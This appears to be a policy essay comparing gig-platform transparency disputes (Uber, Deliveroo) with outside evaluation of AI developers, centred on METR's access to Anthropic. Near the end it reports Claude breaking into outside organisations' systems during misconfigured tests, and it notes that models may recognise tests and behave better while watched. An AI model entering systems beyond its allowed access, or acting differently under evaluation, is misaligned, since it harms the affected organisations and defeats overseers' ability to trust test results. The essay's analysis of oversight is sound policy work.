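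The platform cases mostly support giving outsiders records as well as descriptions. The information CK received did not match her actual profiling, and trip data exposed a careless review at Deliveroo. But Civio found BOSCO's errors without the source code, so a description can be enough when outsiders have a clear rule to compare it with.

AI companies rarely supply anything so definite. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had followed its own safety policy would not establish that the policy was good.

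Publishing the evidence also lets others check the evaluator. Readers can question the Oxford study's finding that Uber's pay became unpredictable, but only because the researchers reported all their scores.

Raw records can be too numerous for any team to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review 9.2 million of them. An outside evaluator who used Claude this way would be relying on a model from the company under examination, and might want to check a sample by hand or with a competitor's model.

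### Power to verify and penalties for refusal

Anthropic now gives METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

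METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes, but they do not give it authority over the company. In the Amsterdam cases, Uber argued that it did not have to explain its software, and the drivers got as far as they did because judges could overrule it. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has no one to overrule the company when it refuses.

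Penalties have a mixed record. Uber let court penalties build up without giving two drivers a proper explanation, and Foodinho kept breaking the rules after its first fine, but Uber improved its data request form before the Dutch authority fined it. As an easier sanction, courts can hold missing evidence against the company that should have supplied it, as the Bologna court did with Deliveroo. A regulator could likewise treat an AI developer's safety claim as unproven until the developer produces the evidence for it.

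The contracted evaluators have been faster than the regulator. METR published its misalignment review less than ten weeks after Anthropic's report, while the Dutch authority took more than six years to rule on Uber's automated deactivations. If a ruling on an AI model took six years, the developer would have replaced the model long before. The two arrangements could work together if evaluators already inside a company could ask a regulator to demand whatever the company had refused to give them.

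Requiring outside testing would not by itself make the testers independent. The Next Web reported that evaluators would have needed no licence under a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress and that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

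### Security, trade secrets, cost and gaming

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. Outside testing can also cause harm directly. The four break-ins by Claude happened in tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet.

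These are reasons to control how outsiders work with the material, as the Oxford researchers did with drivers' files. METR's staff work on equipment that Anthropic supplies, which keeps secrets inside the company but could also let it see what they examine. Such controls can also block access, as in the platform cases, where identity checks that were reasonable in themselves stopped many workers from getting their data.

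Trade secrecy is a more serious objection here than it was for Uber. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and helping competitors build more powerful models faster could increase the danger that METR was studying. But Anthropic decides which passages qualify, whereas European courts have taken that decision away from companies that owe someone an explanation. A regulator could likewise read the redacted evidence and decide whether it should stay secret. Secrecy also harms safety because, as Cotra points out, companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish.

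The assessment of Anthropic's research speed took roughly 27 weeks of full-time work on one question about one company. That much work costs a large developer little, but few people have the expertise to do it, and Just Eat's unions in Spain lacked it too. Companies can reduce the work by documenting their records.

A company that knows exactly how outsiders will test its models can train them to pass. That risk is a good reason to keep some test questions secret, but it does little to justify hiding results or withholding the questions from a confidential evaluator. The Court of Appeal reached a similar compromise when it ordered Uber to disclose the factors and their weights only at an aggregate level.

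### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

A blocked driver is an identifiable person with a particular decision to contest. The driver knows some of the facts, such as where the car was on a given evening, and can compare them with the company's version. If the company was wrong, it can reopen the account or pay the driver's lost earnings.

Many AI risks don't involve an identifiable person who can contest a particular decision. If a model might one day help someone build a weapon, nobody can yet say that it has wronged them, and a remedy after the harm would be worth little to the victims. The French drivers kept their case going for six years because they had lost income. Nobody has that personal reason to pursue a risk like this one, so someone has to be paid or legally obliged to do it.

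The facts in dispute also differ between a driver's case against Uber and outside oversight of AI. Uber's logs should show whether an employee opened a driver's file before the account closed, but records can't establish that the chance of an AI catastrophe is low, and the absence of one so far is only weak evidence. With better access, evaluators can find a bad argument or a broken safeguard, but two competent evaluators with the same records could still estimate the risk differently.

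The comparison works better for harm that has already happened. The organisations whose systems Claude entered can be identified, and Anthropic says it has notified them all. They may have their own logs to check against Anthropic's account, which would put them in a stronger position than most drivers.

Advanced AI is also harder to oversee because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas Uber's fraud software applied the same rules whether or not a judge was examining the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes. Even complete and accurate test records could therefore mislead, so evaluators also need records of what models do in ordinary use.
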